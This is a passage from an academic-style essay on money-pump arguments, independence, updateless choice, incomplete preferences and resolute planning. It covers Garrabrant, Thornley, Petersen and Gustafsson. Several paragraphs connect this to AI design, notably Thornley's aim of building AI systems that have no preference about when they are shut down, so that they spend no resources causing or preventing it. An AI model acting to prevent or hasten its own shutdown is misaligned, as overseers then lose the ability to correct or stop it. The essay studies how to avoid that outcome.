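Reflective stability gives Garrabrant some support against the narrower principle. Before the draw, an agent that knows it would swap expects a score of 4 without the fee, and it could have 6 if it rewrote itself to keep the gamble. But this comparison already uses a ranking that violates independence. An agent with coherent preferences would have no reason to rewrite itself here, because it would rank keeping and swapping the same way before and after the draw. So the argument gives an agent that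 already violates independence a reason to be updateless, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to violate independence.

### Two people sharing one agent

Garrabrant's positive reason for violating independence is fairness. In a November 2022 post on what he calls geometric rationality, he treats a married couple, Alice and Bob, as a single agent deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California. He would like living there much better than in either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference between Atlanta and Boston, which independence forbids.

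Garrabrant's rule ranks a lottery M at least as high as a lottery L exactly when

$$\mathbb{G}_{U\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{O\sim L}\,U(O)\;\leq\;\mathbb{G}_{U\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{O\sim M}\,U(O).$$

Here E is the ordinary expected value over outcomes O, and G is the geometric mean over the utility functions U, weighted by P. For two people with equal weight, this amounts to multiplying their expected utilities. Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 0.2, 0.7 and 1 to Bob, and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 to Alice.

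| Option | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Boston | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.280 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.403 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.376 |

A couple that added the two numbers instead of multiplying them would choose Boston over Atlanta in both cases.

An exploiter might wait until the job falls through and then offer to let them move to Boston for a penny. They would have paid if California had never been a possibility, but now they decline because they are content with Atlanta. Bob did very well in the worlds where the job came through, so in Garrabrant's view he can accept a loss in this one.

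The couple doesn't need to have made the plan. Suppose they get the offer, settle on California without considering anything else, and then see the offer withdrawn. They can still ask what they would have agreed to beforehand, and do that. This differs from McClennen's resolute agent, which keeps a plan it actually adopted.

A reader objected that fairness of this kind doesn't require violating independence. If the description of an outcome includes whether Bob got the offer, a single utility function can rank outcomes by Bob's wishes if he did and by Alice's if he didn't. An agent with that function also goes to California if it can and to Atlanta otherwise, and its preferences are coherent. The reader found this more natural because such an agent cares about events in the world, whereas a geometrically rational agent's preferences depend on its own beliefs.

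But the two agents behave differently when the odds change. With the utilities in the table, the couple plans on Atlanta as the fallback only if the chance of an offer is above 37.5 percent. At lower odds, Bob's prospects are too poor to justify asking him for the concession, so the fallback is Boston. A utility function that depends only on the city and on whether the offer came must give the same fallback at any odds. It can reproduce the couple's choice in Garrabrant's example, but not the change in their fallback as the odds change. The disagreement is about whether the fallback should depend on odds that no longer matter to anyone's future. It should if fairness between Alice and Bob means giving each a fair chance of a good life.

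*On The Independence Axiom* gives a more general reply to objections of this type, which is that if one may add any feature of the situation to the outcomes, no pattern of choices could violate independence and the axiom has no force. That is a fair complaint about unlimited additions, but this reader added only one ordinary fact. With that fact included, the axiom still rules out a fallback that changes with the odds.

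Another criticism was that Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they ended up in Boston, which might leave both better off than the fair plan. Garrabrant answered that he had deliberately picked a decision too big for easy compensation. Critics also cited the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that if a group and all its members have coherent preferences, and the group respects unanimous wishes, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. On this view, multiplying utilities is a procedure for settling disputes and doesn't describe anyone's preferences. But the theorem assumes that the group's preferences satisfy independence, so it can't be used to show that they should. Garrabrant asked why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't, and he thinks a single person can reasonably treat their own competing wishes the same way.

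Dai had found a similar problem in mergers between AI systems. One AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60 percent turned into staples. Neither values anything less. If they merge into an AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will put everything into whichever goal scores higher, so the AI that expects to lose out will refuse to merge. Both might accept an even chance of each goal. But an agent with coherent preferences never ranks a lottery above all of its possible outcomes, so the merged AI couldn't prefer that even chance to the certainty of either goal.

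One reader proposed tossing a coin first and then building an AI that has only the winning goal. The new AI is coherent, but the solution works by binding the parties to the result, as Ulysses had himself bound to the mast. A merged AI that kept both goals and updated on the coin would prefer to toss it again.

Geometric rationality is still closer to a sketch than a theory. Garrabrant restricted his definition to that one post because he didn't think it was good enough for general use. He also wrote in the comments that the series lacked solid theoretical grounding. A later attempt to reconstruct it, *unpacking geometric rationality*, says that he has written little about it on LessWrong recently.

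### One decision with nothing to be coherent with

Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, gave a more radical argument in the same discussion. Coherence is a relation between decisions, so it requires at least two possible situations in which an agent decides. An agent that picks one policy for everything it will ever observe makes only one decision, in one situation, so there is, in Nesov's words, "nothing else out there" for that decision to be coherent with.

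Independence, for example, connects the choice between a certain million and an even gamble with the choice between the same two options after each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. The ticket holder who chooses a policy at the start picks one policy from a single list. To find out what the agent would pick from a different list, someone would have to forbid most of its policies after it had settled its preferences but before it decided, and the agent would have to update on the ban. Nesov argued that this isn't what happens to an updateless agent. Garrabrant agreed, and said this makes it strange that people state UDT in terms of expected utility at all.

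Transitivity and completeness also concern more than one choice, so the argument would seem to make those axioms unnecessary too, which is a reason to doubt it. The axioms apply to an agent's ranking of prospects, and an agent can have a ranking without ever acting on most of it. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two prospects if one were to compare them, and he objects to a combination of preferences because of what it would force an agent to do in some possible situation. An agent that in fact decides only once still has such dispositions.

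The view also faces a practical difficulty, because someone who designs an agent usually has to give it a rule before knowing which policies it will choose from. The designer therefore has to consider many possible lists of policies, and can ask whether the rule chooses consistently across them.

Nesov didn't think the argument removed the need for coherence either. He wrote that coherence "of unclear kind" needs a place in any decision theory and motivates something other than pure updatelessness. In his view, both approaches have glaring flaws. Expected utility theory makes agents update when they shouldn't, and updateless choice has no concept of coherence. He concluded that neither can be used to refute the other while both are incomplete, and that expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness.

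### Joining McClennen to updateless choice

Garrabrant made his case without using McClennen's work. *On The Independence Axiom*, posted in 2026, connects the two. It starts from Hammond's theorem and adopts McClennen's response, which is to keep to one's plans and give up separability. It then argues that the updating Garrabrant criticises is formally the same as evaluating each branch separately, which independence requires. If so, philosophers of dynamic choice and researchers on updateless agents reached the same conclusion in different ways.

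The parallel is real, but "the same thing" is too strong. Updateless choice makes it safe to violate independence but does not require it. An ordinary UDT agent, for example, refuses to update when it pays Omega and still satisfies independence. One commenter on the post argued that UDT violates only a "common sense" version of independence and satisfies the axiom itself when it chooses a policy. In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Benja Fallenstein even starts from a choice among complete plans and argues for the axiom.

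The author later added a clarification that further weakens the claim of convergence. The author says that the independence axiom concerns how to value a probability distribution over outcomes, while UDT and FDT concern which distribution an action leads to, and calls the two questions "orthogonal". That fits FDT's account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. It doesn't fit the choice of a policy before updating, which is the part of UDT that Garrabrant's argument uses and which does affect what an agent can safely value.

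The author's example of an agent that violates independence and still does well comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Its agents maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. Suppose a fair coin increases a stake by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. Staking everything raises average wealth by 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. Staking a quarter of one's wealth each time multiplies it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125 over the same two results, so it grows by about 0.6 percent a round.

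According to the post, such an agent values bets by the logarithm of wealth when gains multiply, and by wealth itself when they add. The author concludes that the agent violates independence, because how it values a bet depends on the surrounding process. The author also counts it as resolute, because it evaluates its whole trajectory and keeps to its strategy.

Commenters disputed both conclusions. One argued that an ordinary expected utility maximiser who values the logarithm of final wealth would make the same choices, and that this agent satisfies independence by construction. On this view, the process changes the agent's best strategy but not its preferences. The author replied that the two agents choose differently when gains are additive, because the growth-rate agent then ignores risk completely while the log-utility agent stays cautious. The commenter answered that the difference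 almost vanishes for small bets, and that ignoring risk is a poor way to pursue growth when a bet could cost half one's wealth.

The author answered more fully that the agent's preferences apply to wealth together with the process that produces it. This doesn't make the example work. If the process counts as part of the outcome, there may be no violation of independence. If it doesn't, the agent can rank two plans differently even though they give the same distribution of final wealth. Such an agent has no ranking of prospects, so independence has nothing to constrain, and the agent can't follow the rule of choosing the policy with the best prospect.

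Another commenter noticed that the post never shows the growth-rate agent following a plan that it would abandon if it reconsidered. In the coin game, the agent stakes a quarter of its wealth each round whether it decides everything at the start or decides again each time, so it doesn't need resolve. The ticket holder who turns down a million illustrates the post's main claim much better.

### How far the argument reaches

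Asked whether updateless agents with suitable preferences still have utility functions, Garrabrant agreed that they do if they satisfy independence, but said he saw no good argument that they should. He wrote of rational agents in general, "I am only saying that they don't have to." An updateless agent may still maximise expected utility, and Garrabrant's suggestion that AI systems able to modify themselves might become updateless doesn't imply that they would lack a utility function.

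The argument also leaves the other axioms largely intact. When Garrabrant describes what UDT could use in place of expected utility, he asks for a complete ranking, with ties allowed. His geometric rule gives every lottery a number, so any two lotteries can be compared and the ranking can't contain a cycle.

Garrabrant's complaint about updating also applies less well to the money pump against cyclic preferences. The Upfront Money Pump involves no chance events. The agent knows every offer in advance, and by the third offer it has learned only that it refused the first two. It therefore hasn't stopped caring about a possible world because of how some uncertainty turned out. A policy of refusing every offer still saves the agent from paying, but Garrabrant's complaint can't justify following that policy.

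## The view that a plan can protect incomplete preferences at no cost

In both of the money pumps discussed so far, an agent that keeps to its plan has to act against one of its preferences. The ticket holder turns down a million dollars that it would take if that were its only choice, and the agent with cyclic preferences refuses C although it prefers C to A. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that whether a plan requires this depends on which axiom the agent violates. If the agent's preferences are merely incomplete, he thinks it never has to act against them, because the plan only has to settle choices that the preferences leave open.

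Thornley wants to design AI systems that have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, so that they won't spend resources on causing or preventing their own shutdown. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such gaps in an agent's preferences make it miss out on things it wants. If so, a capable system would have a reason to fill its gaps, and the design might not last.

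### The egg and the album

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them, even if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this kind of incompleteness a preferential gap.

Let A be the egg, B the album, and A⁻ the egg with a dollar less. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and knows it will get an offer to trade A for B. If it accepts, it will then get an offer to trade B for A⁻. Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

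A careless agent can accept both offers, since neither would give it something it likes less than what it holds. It then has the egg and has lost a dollar. If it decides on each offer by tossing a fair coin, it accepts both a quarter of the time.

Looking ahead doesn't prevent the loss if the agent reasons afresh at each step. At first it rules out A⁻, because A is better, and it may accept the first offer, intending to end up with B. When the second offer comes, only B and A⁻ are left. It prefers neither to the other, so it may take A⁻ after all.

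The agent can prevent this by remembering a simple plan to keep the album if it trades the egg for it. It can then end up with either the egg or the album, but never with A⁻. Following the plan at the second offer means choosing the album over A⁻, which the agent has no preference against doing.

### Breaking ties and overriding preferences

The three kinds of incoherent preferences make different demands on an agent that keeps to its plan.

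| Preferences | Point where the plan matters | What the plan requires | Stand-alone preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Second offer, holding the album | Keep B, refuse A⁻ | None |
| Cyclic | Third offer of the Upfront Money Pump | Keep A, refuse C | C over A |
| Violating independence | After the ticket wins | Keep the gamble, refuse $1 million | $1 million over the gamble |

No plan lets the cyclic agent avoid paying in the Upfront Money Pump without going against a strict preference. To end up with B, the agent must pass over A⁻ at the first offer, although it prefers A⁻ to B. To end up with C, it must pass over B, which it prefers to C.

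One critic asked Thornley why acting against local preferences should count as a drawback, given that the agent can't be money-pumped. The critic pointed out that people treat the willingness to do this in Newcomb's problem as a strength of resolute choice. Someone who accepts that reasoning will see little special about incomplete preferences. Thornley's contrast is more convincing to people who doubt that a plan can make it rational to take the option one likes less. They can reject resolute choice for cyclic preferences and still accept it as a way of breaking ties.

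### The Caprice Rule

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley turned the remembered plan into a general rule. It treats an agent with incomplete preferences as having several utility functions, and the agent prefers one option to another only if none of the functions ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. The Caprice Rule has two parts:

1. Do not make a sequence of trades with result X if another available sequence has a result Y such that

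$$u(Y)\geq u(X)\ \text{for every } u, \quad\text{and}\quad u(Y)>u(X)\ \text{for at least one } u.$$

2. Choose arbitrarily, or at random, among the sequences that remain.

The name comes from a rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions.

Suppose one utility function ranks the egg above the album and gives A, A⁻ and B the values 10, 9 and 5. The other ranks the album above the egg and gives them 5, 4 and 10. Accepting both trades leads to A⁻, which has a lower value than A on both functions, so the first part of the rule excludes that sequence. The agent may still refuse the first trade or accept only the first.

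The rule also deals with a second pump, in which the last offer is an improvement. The agent holds A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A⁺, which is the egg with an extra dollar. An agent that refuses the first trade pays nothing but keeps A when it could have had A⁺. The Caprice Rule forbids this refusal, so the agent makes the first trade and then either keeps B or trades it for A⁺.

Simpler rules fail in at least one of the two pumps. Wentworth and Lorell considered an agent that works like a committee and refuses any trade that is worse according to at least one of its utility functions. Wentworth had earlier suggested that the agent trade only for something it strictly prefers. The two rules differ only when an offer is exactly as good as what the agent has, and both fail in the improving pump.

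| Rule | Last offer is A⁻ | Last offer is A⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse freely where there is no preference | May end with A⁻ | May end with A |
| Refuse any trade that is worse on some utility function | Keeps A | Misses A⁺ and keeps A |
| Trade only for something strictly preferred | Keeps A | Misses A⁺ and keeps A |
| Caprice Rule | Ends with A or B | Ends with B or A⁺ |

Thornley has a short proof that an agent never has to act against a strict preference to avoid the first kind of loss. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between X and Y. Since it foresaw this choice, it would have turned down A only if at least one of X and Y was not worse than A. If X is worse than A, the agent has to take Y to avoid the loss. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred X to Y. But then it would prefer A to X and X to Y, and therefore A to Y. Both options would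 be worse than A, so the agent would not have turned A down.

The "therefore" step in that proof depends on strict preferences being transitive, so the proof doesn't cover cyclic preferences. The Caprice Rule can't even be stated for them, because no set of utility functions produces a cycle under the rule's definition of preference.

Wentworth objected that a real agent often doesn't know which trades will come later. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. If A⁺ has the values 11 and 6 in the improving pump and will be offered with probability q, then trading A for B and accepting A⁺ if possible is worth 5 + 6q on the first utility function and 10 − 4q on the second. Keeping A is worth 10 and 5. The agent must make the first trade only if q is at least 5/6. At lower probabilities it may do either, and keeping A isn't a mistake given what it knows.

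If the agent didn't foresee an offer, memory still protects it in ordinary trading, where it can always keep what it has. An agent surprised by the offer of A⁻ can remember that it once held A, and refuse. Refusing offers worse than something it gave up never makes it miss a trade it strictly wants. If it preferred the new offer to its current holding, and preferred something it had given up to the new offer, then by transitivity it would have preferred what it gave up to its current holding, and so should not have given it up. The missed gain is harder to avoid, because an agent has no reason to accept the album for the sake of an improvement it has never thought of, though an agent with complete preferences can miss out in the same way.

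### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises this defence. An agent is "unexploitable" if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is "opportunistic" if it also never accepts a sure loss, or misses a sure gain, when its preferences leave the choice open. The egg pump threatens only the second property, since nothing compels the agent to take A⁻.

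The results require only Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition than transitivity. It forbids any chain of options in which each is at least as good as the next but the last is strictly better than the first. This rules out the coffee drinker's cycle but allows an agent to find A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, while being unable to compare A with C. Richard Bradley, in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), argued that rationality requires no more than this once one gives up completeness.

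Petersen starts from Bradley's choice rule, Strong Maximality. The agent first discards every option to which it prefers another available one, and then discards any option it finds exactly as good as one it has discarded. For example, if the agent prefers A to C, finds B exactly as good as C, and can't compare A with B, it keeps only A. For an agent with transitive preferences, the second step changes nothing, because such an agent would also prefer A to B and so discard B in the first step.

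Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds memory. A plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- It is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy earlier.

At the second offer in the egg pump, B and A⁻ both meet the first condition. But B was acceptable at the start and A⁻ wasn't, because A was still available and the agent prefers A to A⁻. The second condition therefore excludes A⁻. Since this condition only narrows down plans that are already acceptable, it never forces the agent to take something it likes less.

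Petersen proves separate results for different ways of choosing over time, all for agents that are Suzumura consistent.

| How the agent chooses | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with Strong Maximality | No uncertainty | Nothing compels it to accept a sure loss, but it may drift into one |
| Naive choice, with the dynamic rule | No uncertainty | It ends only with outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start |
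| Naive choice, with the dynamic rule | Uncertainty, with probabilities that don't depend on later plans | A plan acceptable at the start stays acceptable, and no plan becomes acceptable later |
| Backward induction, with Strong Maximality | No uncertainty | It can still miss the best available outcomes |
| Backward induction, with the dynamic rule | With or without uncertainty | Its earlier and later judgements of plans agree |

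The naive agent in the second row doesn't need to be resolute in McClennen's full sense. It can reconsider at every step and switch between acceptable plans, as long as it remembers which plans were acceptable before. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute choice, because a resolute agent by construction never carries out a plan it judged inferior at the start.

The failure in the fourth row arises because backward induction compares only a few options at a time. Suppose an agent has the preferences from the Strong Maximality example and must choose between taking B at once and moving on to a choice between A and C. It predicts that it would choose A over C, then compares A with B. It can't rank them, so it may take B. If it had compared all three options together, it would have excluded B because B is no better than C.

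The results for uncertainty need further assumptions. The agent's preferences must not change as it moves through the tree, which excludes cases like Ulysses and the sirens. It must also evaluate a plan by its expected value on each of the utility functions that represent its preferences. If e is a chance event and π_e is the part of plan π that follows it, then for every u,

$$V_u(\pi)=\sum_e P(e)\,V_u(\pi_e).$$

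Because of this formula, the agent can follow its plan without going against a preference. Suppose that after some event the agent strictly preferred another continuation to the planned one. That continuation would be at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. Substituting it would have improved the whole plan in the same way, so the agent would have rejected the original plan at the start.

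Preferences that violate independence don't allow such a sum, so the argument doesn't apply to the ticket holder. The theorem is about agents that give up completeness but keep most of the rest of expected utility theory.

When a predictor is involved, the best plan can override a strict preference. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the chance of seeing a full box depends on what the agent would do on seeing it, so an agent that keeps to the best plan leaves the $1,000 behind although it would rather have it. This has nothing to do with incompleteness, since a coherent agent faces the same choice. Petersen's result for backward induction applies to problems of this type, but in this example it guarantees only that the agent expects to take both boxes and then does so, which doesn't make the agent any richer.

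Petersen has since returned to the subject in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, two views can conflict in quite ordinary decisions. One is the economist Robert Aumann's argument that completeness is not a compelling requirement, and the other is most theorists' view that a rational agent should be consistent over time. The paper characterises the most permissive rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. It therefore addresses how much freedom such an agent can keep, whereas the earlier work mainly showed that a safe rule exists.

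### Whether it is irrational to drop the plan

Gustafsson considers a limited form of resolute choice that he calls the Conservative Approach, one of six defences of resoluteness that he rejects. On this approach, an agent should follow its plan unless it prefers to deviate. Thornley's agent doesn't prefer A⁻ to B at the second offer, so the approach requires it to keep the album.

Gustafsson objects that deviating at that point does not seem irrational. The agent can no longer get A. It has no preference between B and A⁻, the two options it has left, and either choice would have been fine if someone had offered it just those two. It is hard to see how an earlier intention could make one of them a mistake. If deviating is permissible, a fully rational agent with incomplete preferences can lose a dollar for nothing.

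This is a good objection to the claim that the plan binds the agent. The underlying issue is again separability. Thornley's agent doesn't act against its preferences, but it violates separability because the plan it remembers makes its choice between B and A⁻ depend on an option that is no longer available.

A defender can answer that having no preference between two options doesn't always make both permissible. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that agents with incomplete preferences can be rational over time, and that the link between preference and permission is subtler than people usually assume. If preferences don't settle a choice, something else may. A natural candidate is the fact that one option would complete a pointless loss, since an agent that takes A⁻ can't explain why it didn't just keep A.

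Dependence on past choices resembles the sunk cost effect, in which people stick with something because of what they gave up for it. Psychologists usually count this as an error, but *Choices without preferences*, a 2025 paper in *Psychological Review*, argues that an analysis of rational choice with incomplete preferences helps explain both this effect and the tendency to stay with the status quo. Keeping the album because one gave up the egg for it is not obviously foolish.

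The pump argument is also weak in itself, because Gustafsson's bridging principle applies only to preferences that would force an agent to be irrational, and incomplete preferences don't force the agent to take A⁻. To show that they are irrational, one needs the stronger principle that preferences are irrational if they even permit a sure loss. That principle is harder to accept when the agent can easily avoid the loss without giving up anything it wants.

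### Behaving as planned without being required to

Thornley has another reply, which grants Gustafsson's point about rationality. People who use money pumps to predict how AI systems will behave need to show that advanced systems will have complete preferences, which is a separate question from whether rationality requires them. A system that follows the Caprice Rule won't lose the dollar, even if losing it would have been rational.

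This reply works against the prediction. If advanced systems can avoid sure losses with gaps in their preferences, then avoiding those losses gives them no reason to fill the gaps. But the reply doesn't favour incomplete preferences in particular. A program with cyclic preferences could also carry out a stored policy and refuse C, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. So if only behaviour counts, the Upfront Money Pump also fails as a prediction.

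At the third offer, the cyclic agent prefers what it would get by abandoning its policy, so it has a motive to do that if it can. Thornley's agent, whose preferences are incomplete, has no such motive at the second offer. But it also has no stand-alone preference for keeping the album, so its preferences won't correct it if the rule fails. A small flaw in its training could be enough to make it take A⁻.

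The agent's preferences give it a reason to want some safeguard in advance. If it expected to take A⁻ at the second offer, it would refuse the first, because it prefers A to A⁻. But it could protect itself equally well by refusing the first offer or by resolving to keep B, and nothing in its preferences favours the second method. A designer could therefore give an agent the Caprice Rule, and the agent would have no reason to remove it. It is less clear that an agent without the rule would invent it. Thornley also admits that an agent may not mind losing the gaps in its preferences, which bears on whether it would end up behaving as if they were complete.

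If preference gaps are safe, the case for the other axioms is weaker too. Gustafsson notes that his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so they don't apply as they stand to an agent with gaps. Thornley concludes that money pumps don't adequately support any of the axioms. That conclusion is too strong for strict cycles. The Upfront Money Pump uses only the preferences for A over A⁻, A⁻ over B, B over C and C over A, so it works just as well against an agent with gaps elsewhere in its preferences.

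## The view that keeping to a plan does not defend incoherent preferences

Thornley needs a plan only to settle choices that an agent's preferences leave open. If the preferences are cyclic or violate independence, the plan has to make the agent turn down something it prefers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks how a plan could do that and finds no answer that defends the preferences. He accepts that a resolute agent would keep its money but denies that this makes its preferences rational.

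### Five explanations of one refusal

At the third offer of the Upfront Money Pump, an agent with cyclic preferences has refused A⁻ and B, and can now keep A or trade it for C. It prefers C, but a resolute agent keeps A anyway. Gustafsson finds five explanations for this in the literature. The Conservative Approach doesn't help here, because it lets an agent drop its plan whenever it prefers to.

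| Approach | Why the agent keeps A | Writers Gustafsson cites |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | It follows the plan although it prefers C | David Gauthier, Lara Buchak |
| Revision | Adopting the plan made it prefer A to C | McClennen |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan made it unable to take C | Robert Strotz, Hammond |
| Second-Order | It prefers C, but a higher-order preference for steadfastness outweighs this | McClennen |
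| Fine-Grained | It prefers "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having broken it" | Mark Machina, McClennen |

McClennen appears three times because Gustafsson finds different accounts in works that McClennen published between 1985 and 2009.

Gustafsson objects to the Counter-Preferential Approach on the grounds that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. The descriptions of the outcomes already cover everything the agent cares about, so if the agent prefers C all things considered, nothing else could count in favour of A. Gauthier would answer that the plan still benefits the agent, because without it the agent would have ended up with A⁻. That is a good reason to adopt the plan at the start, but by the third offer A⁻ is no longer available, and the only alternative to A is C, which the agent prefers.

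On the Revision Approach, the agent comes to prefer A to A⁻, B and C when it adopts the plan, so the offers no longer tempt it. This stops the pump, but it supports Gustafsson's conclusion. If an agent has to change its preferences to avoid exploitation, the original ones still seem irrational. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He takes the same view of evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped indefinitely. He thinks those who stop by revising their preferences have learned the lesson of the argument.

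The Constraint Approach requires an odd account of ability, since planning to refuse an offer doesn't normally make a person unable to accept it. An agent that did lose the ability would be like Ulysses tied to the mast, and would face a different problem from the original money pump, in which the agent can accept every offer.

On the Second-Order Approach, the agent still prefers C to A but also wants to be steadfast, and this wish overrides that preference. Gustafsson replies that the axioms apply to an agent's overall preferences. If the wish to be steadfast determines what the agent does, it belongs in the overall ranking and there is no need for a second level.

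The Fine-Grained Approach accepts that point and treats keeping or breaking a plan as part of the outcome. An agent may prefer C to A when no plan is involved, yet prefer keeping A as planned to breaking the plan to take C. Its preferences over these more detailed outcomes need not contain a cycle. Gustafsson thinks such preferences are irrational, because merely having decided to do something is no reason to do it, and the agent's original reasons for the plan no longer apply at the third offer.

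The agent might instead care about not being money-pumped. In the standard pump, where it pays last, Gustafsson treats this as a concern with sunk costs, because once only B and A⁻ are left, the agent can't have A for free whatever it does. He extends this reply to the upfront pump, where the agent decides whether to pay before it has lost anything. After the first offer, nobody can make it pay for A, so a wish to avoid paying has no effect on its later choices. It would take C at the third offer and B at the second. Since it can foresee this, Gustafsson argues, it should regard A as already lost and compare A⁻ with B.

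Gustafsson does allow some details of this kind into the outcomes. Machina describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it but prefers tossing a coin to choosing. When the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother wants Abigail to have the treat, so a branch that is now closed seems to affect her preference. Gustafsson explains that she cares about fairness, which makes Abigail getting the treat after a toss a different outcome from getting it without one. He treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference.

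This rule counts fairness but not loyalty to one's own plans. Gustafsson acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. He needs some such limit, since otherwise a clever description could make any series of choices satisfy the axioms. But the limit weakens his case against people who value being steadfast, because the money pump was supposed to show that their preferences fail by their own standards, and he instead has to tell them that they care about the wrong thing.

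### The updateless agent and Thornley's dilemma

In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Thornley condenses Gustafsson's case into a dilemma. A resolute agent may act against its own preferences at the moment of choice, which seems instrumentally irrational. Or it may have changed its preferences, in which case it hasn't defended its original ones. Under the Constraint Approach, the agent can't take C, so it neither overrides nor changes any preference. But removing that option changes the decision problem, so this approach doesn't defend the original preferences either.

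An agent following UDT is hard to place among the five approaches. It ranks policies the same way at the last offer as at the first, which rules out the Revision Approach. It needs no extra preference for steadfastness, and its outcomes can be described without mentioning plans. The Constraint Approach looks closer because the program can return only f*(X), but the output of any deterministic program is fixed in this sense, including one that uses backward induction. If a fixed output removed an agent's options, no deterministic program would ever have a choice.

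The remaining option is the Counter-Preferential Approach, which fits the program even though the program never consults a preference for C over A at the third offer. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition. An agent with cyclic preferences would rank C above A if it compared them, so on his view it acts against that preference whether or not it makes the comparison.

*On The Independence Axiom* offers a better reply, which is that the agent's preferences were always about whole trajectories. They favour the same plan at every step, so the agent neither overrides nor changes them. The plan and the preferences seem to conflict when we assume that the agent's real preferences must concern only what is left at each step.

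This works for the ticket holder whose preferences violate independence. Under the six-world rule, the holder ranks keeping the gamble above swapping it for the million both before and after the draw, because it still counts the worlds where the ticket lost. Its stand-alone preference for a certain million over an even gamble is about a different pair of prospects, so it can turn down the million without acting against any of its preferences.

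Gustafsson would reply that the draw is over, so the agent does now face a choice between a certain million and an even gamble. But this leaves the losing worlds out of the calculation, which an updateless agent refuses to do. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical response to Gustafsson's book, objects that his whole case, including his argument against resolute choice, relies on separability. The objection is fair in the ticket holder's case. Gustafsson assumes separability until he reaches resolute choice, where he is supposed to defend it, and there he has to ignore the closed branches to find a preference that the agent violates.

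Ordinary intuition still supports him, since most people would say that someone with a winning ticket is choosing between a million and a gamble. But that intuition comes from everyday problems, where an agent with coherent preferences can safely ignore branches that can no longer be reached.

The trajectory reply fails for cyclic preferences because considering whole policies doesn't remove the conflict. The upfront pump contains no chance events, so each policy leads to one certain result. Refusing every offer leads to A, and refusing twice before accepting leads to C. An agent that prefers C to A therefore prefers the second policy to the first. As Gustafsson points out, when the agent made the plan, it already preferred that it would choose C over A. Any other policy would have raised the same problem, because the agent's preferences over whole policies form the same cycle.

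An agent with cyclic preferences thus can't defend its refusal by saying that it is carrying out the policy it likes best. It can instead say that it followed a sensible rule for choosing when every option loses to another, such as never picking a souring of an available option. The rule may be good advice, but it requires the agent to leave some of its preferences unsatisfied.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends preferences like the ticket holder's in another way. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, asks whether an agent values prospects in their own right or only for the outcomes they might lead to. Suppose the ticket holder values certainty for itself. Then a winning draw gives it a chance to have something it wants. A critic who counts only the final money ignores this end, so the critic can't show that paying the exploiter's fee was a failure by the agent's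 own standards. Now suppose the ticket holder values prospects only for the money they may bring. Then certainty is not one of its ends, and turning down the certain million doesn't go against anything it ultimately cares about. In this case it can avoid the loss and keep preferences that violate separability.

### Charging a fee for the plan

Gustafsson has a further argument against the Revision and Constraint Approaches. On either approach, an agent can simply refuse the first offer, or it can refuse and also adopt a plan that changes its preferences or removes its later options. If adopting such a plan is possible, it belongs in the decision tree as a separate option, and the original pump doesn't include it.

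One could add the option, but one could also attach a price to it. Suppose the exploiter asks for $1 at the first offer, and adopting the plan costs $2. The agent can have A minus $1 by accepting the offer or A minus $2 by adopting the plan. If it refuses without a plan, it will end up with B. Adopting the plan is worse than accepting, so the agent rules it out. It is then back in the original pump and pays the dollar. It could still have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but without the plan it won't.

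This argument needs an event that can be counted against the agent, and there is none if the agent has followed UDT from the start. Such an agent makes every decision by comparing policies, so it refuses in the same way whether or not it has a plan.

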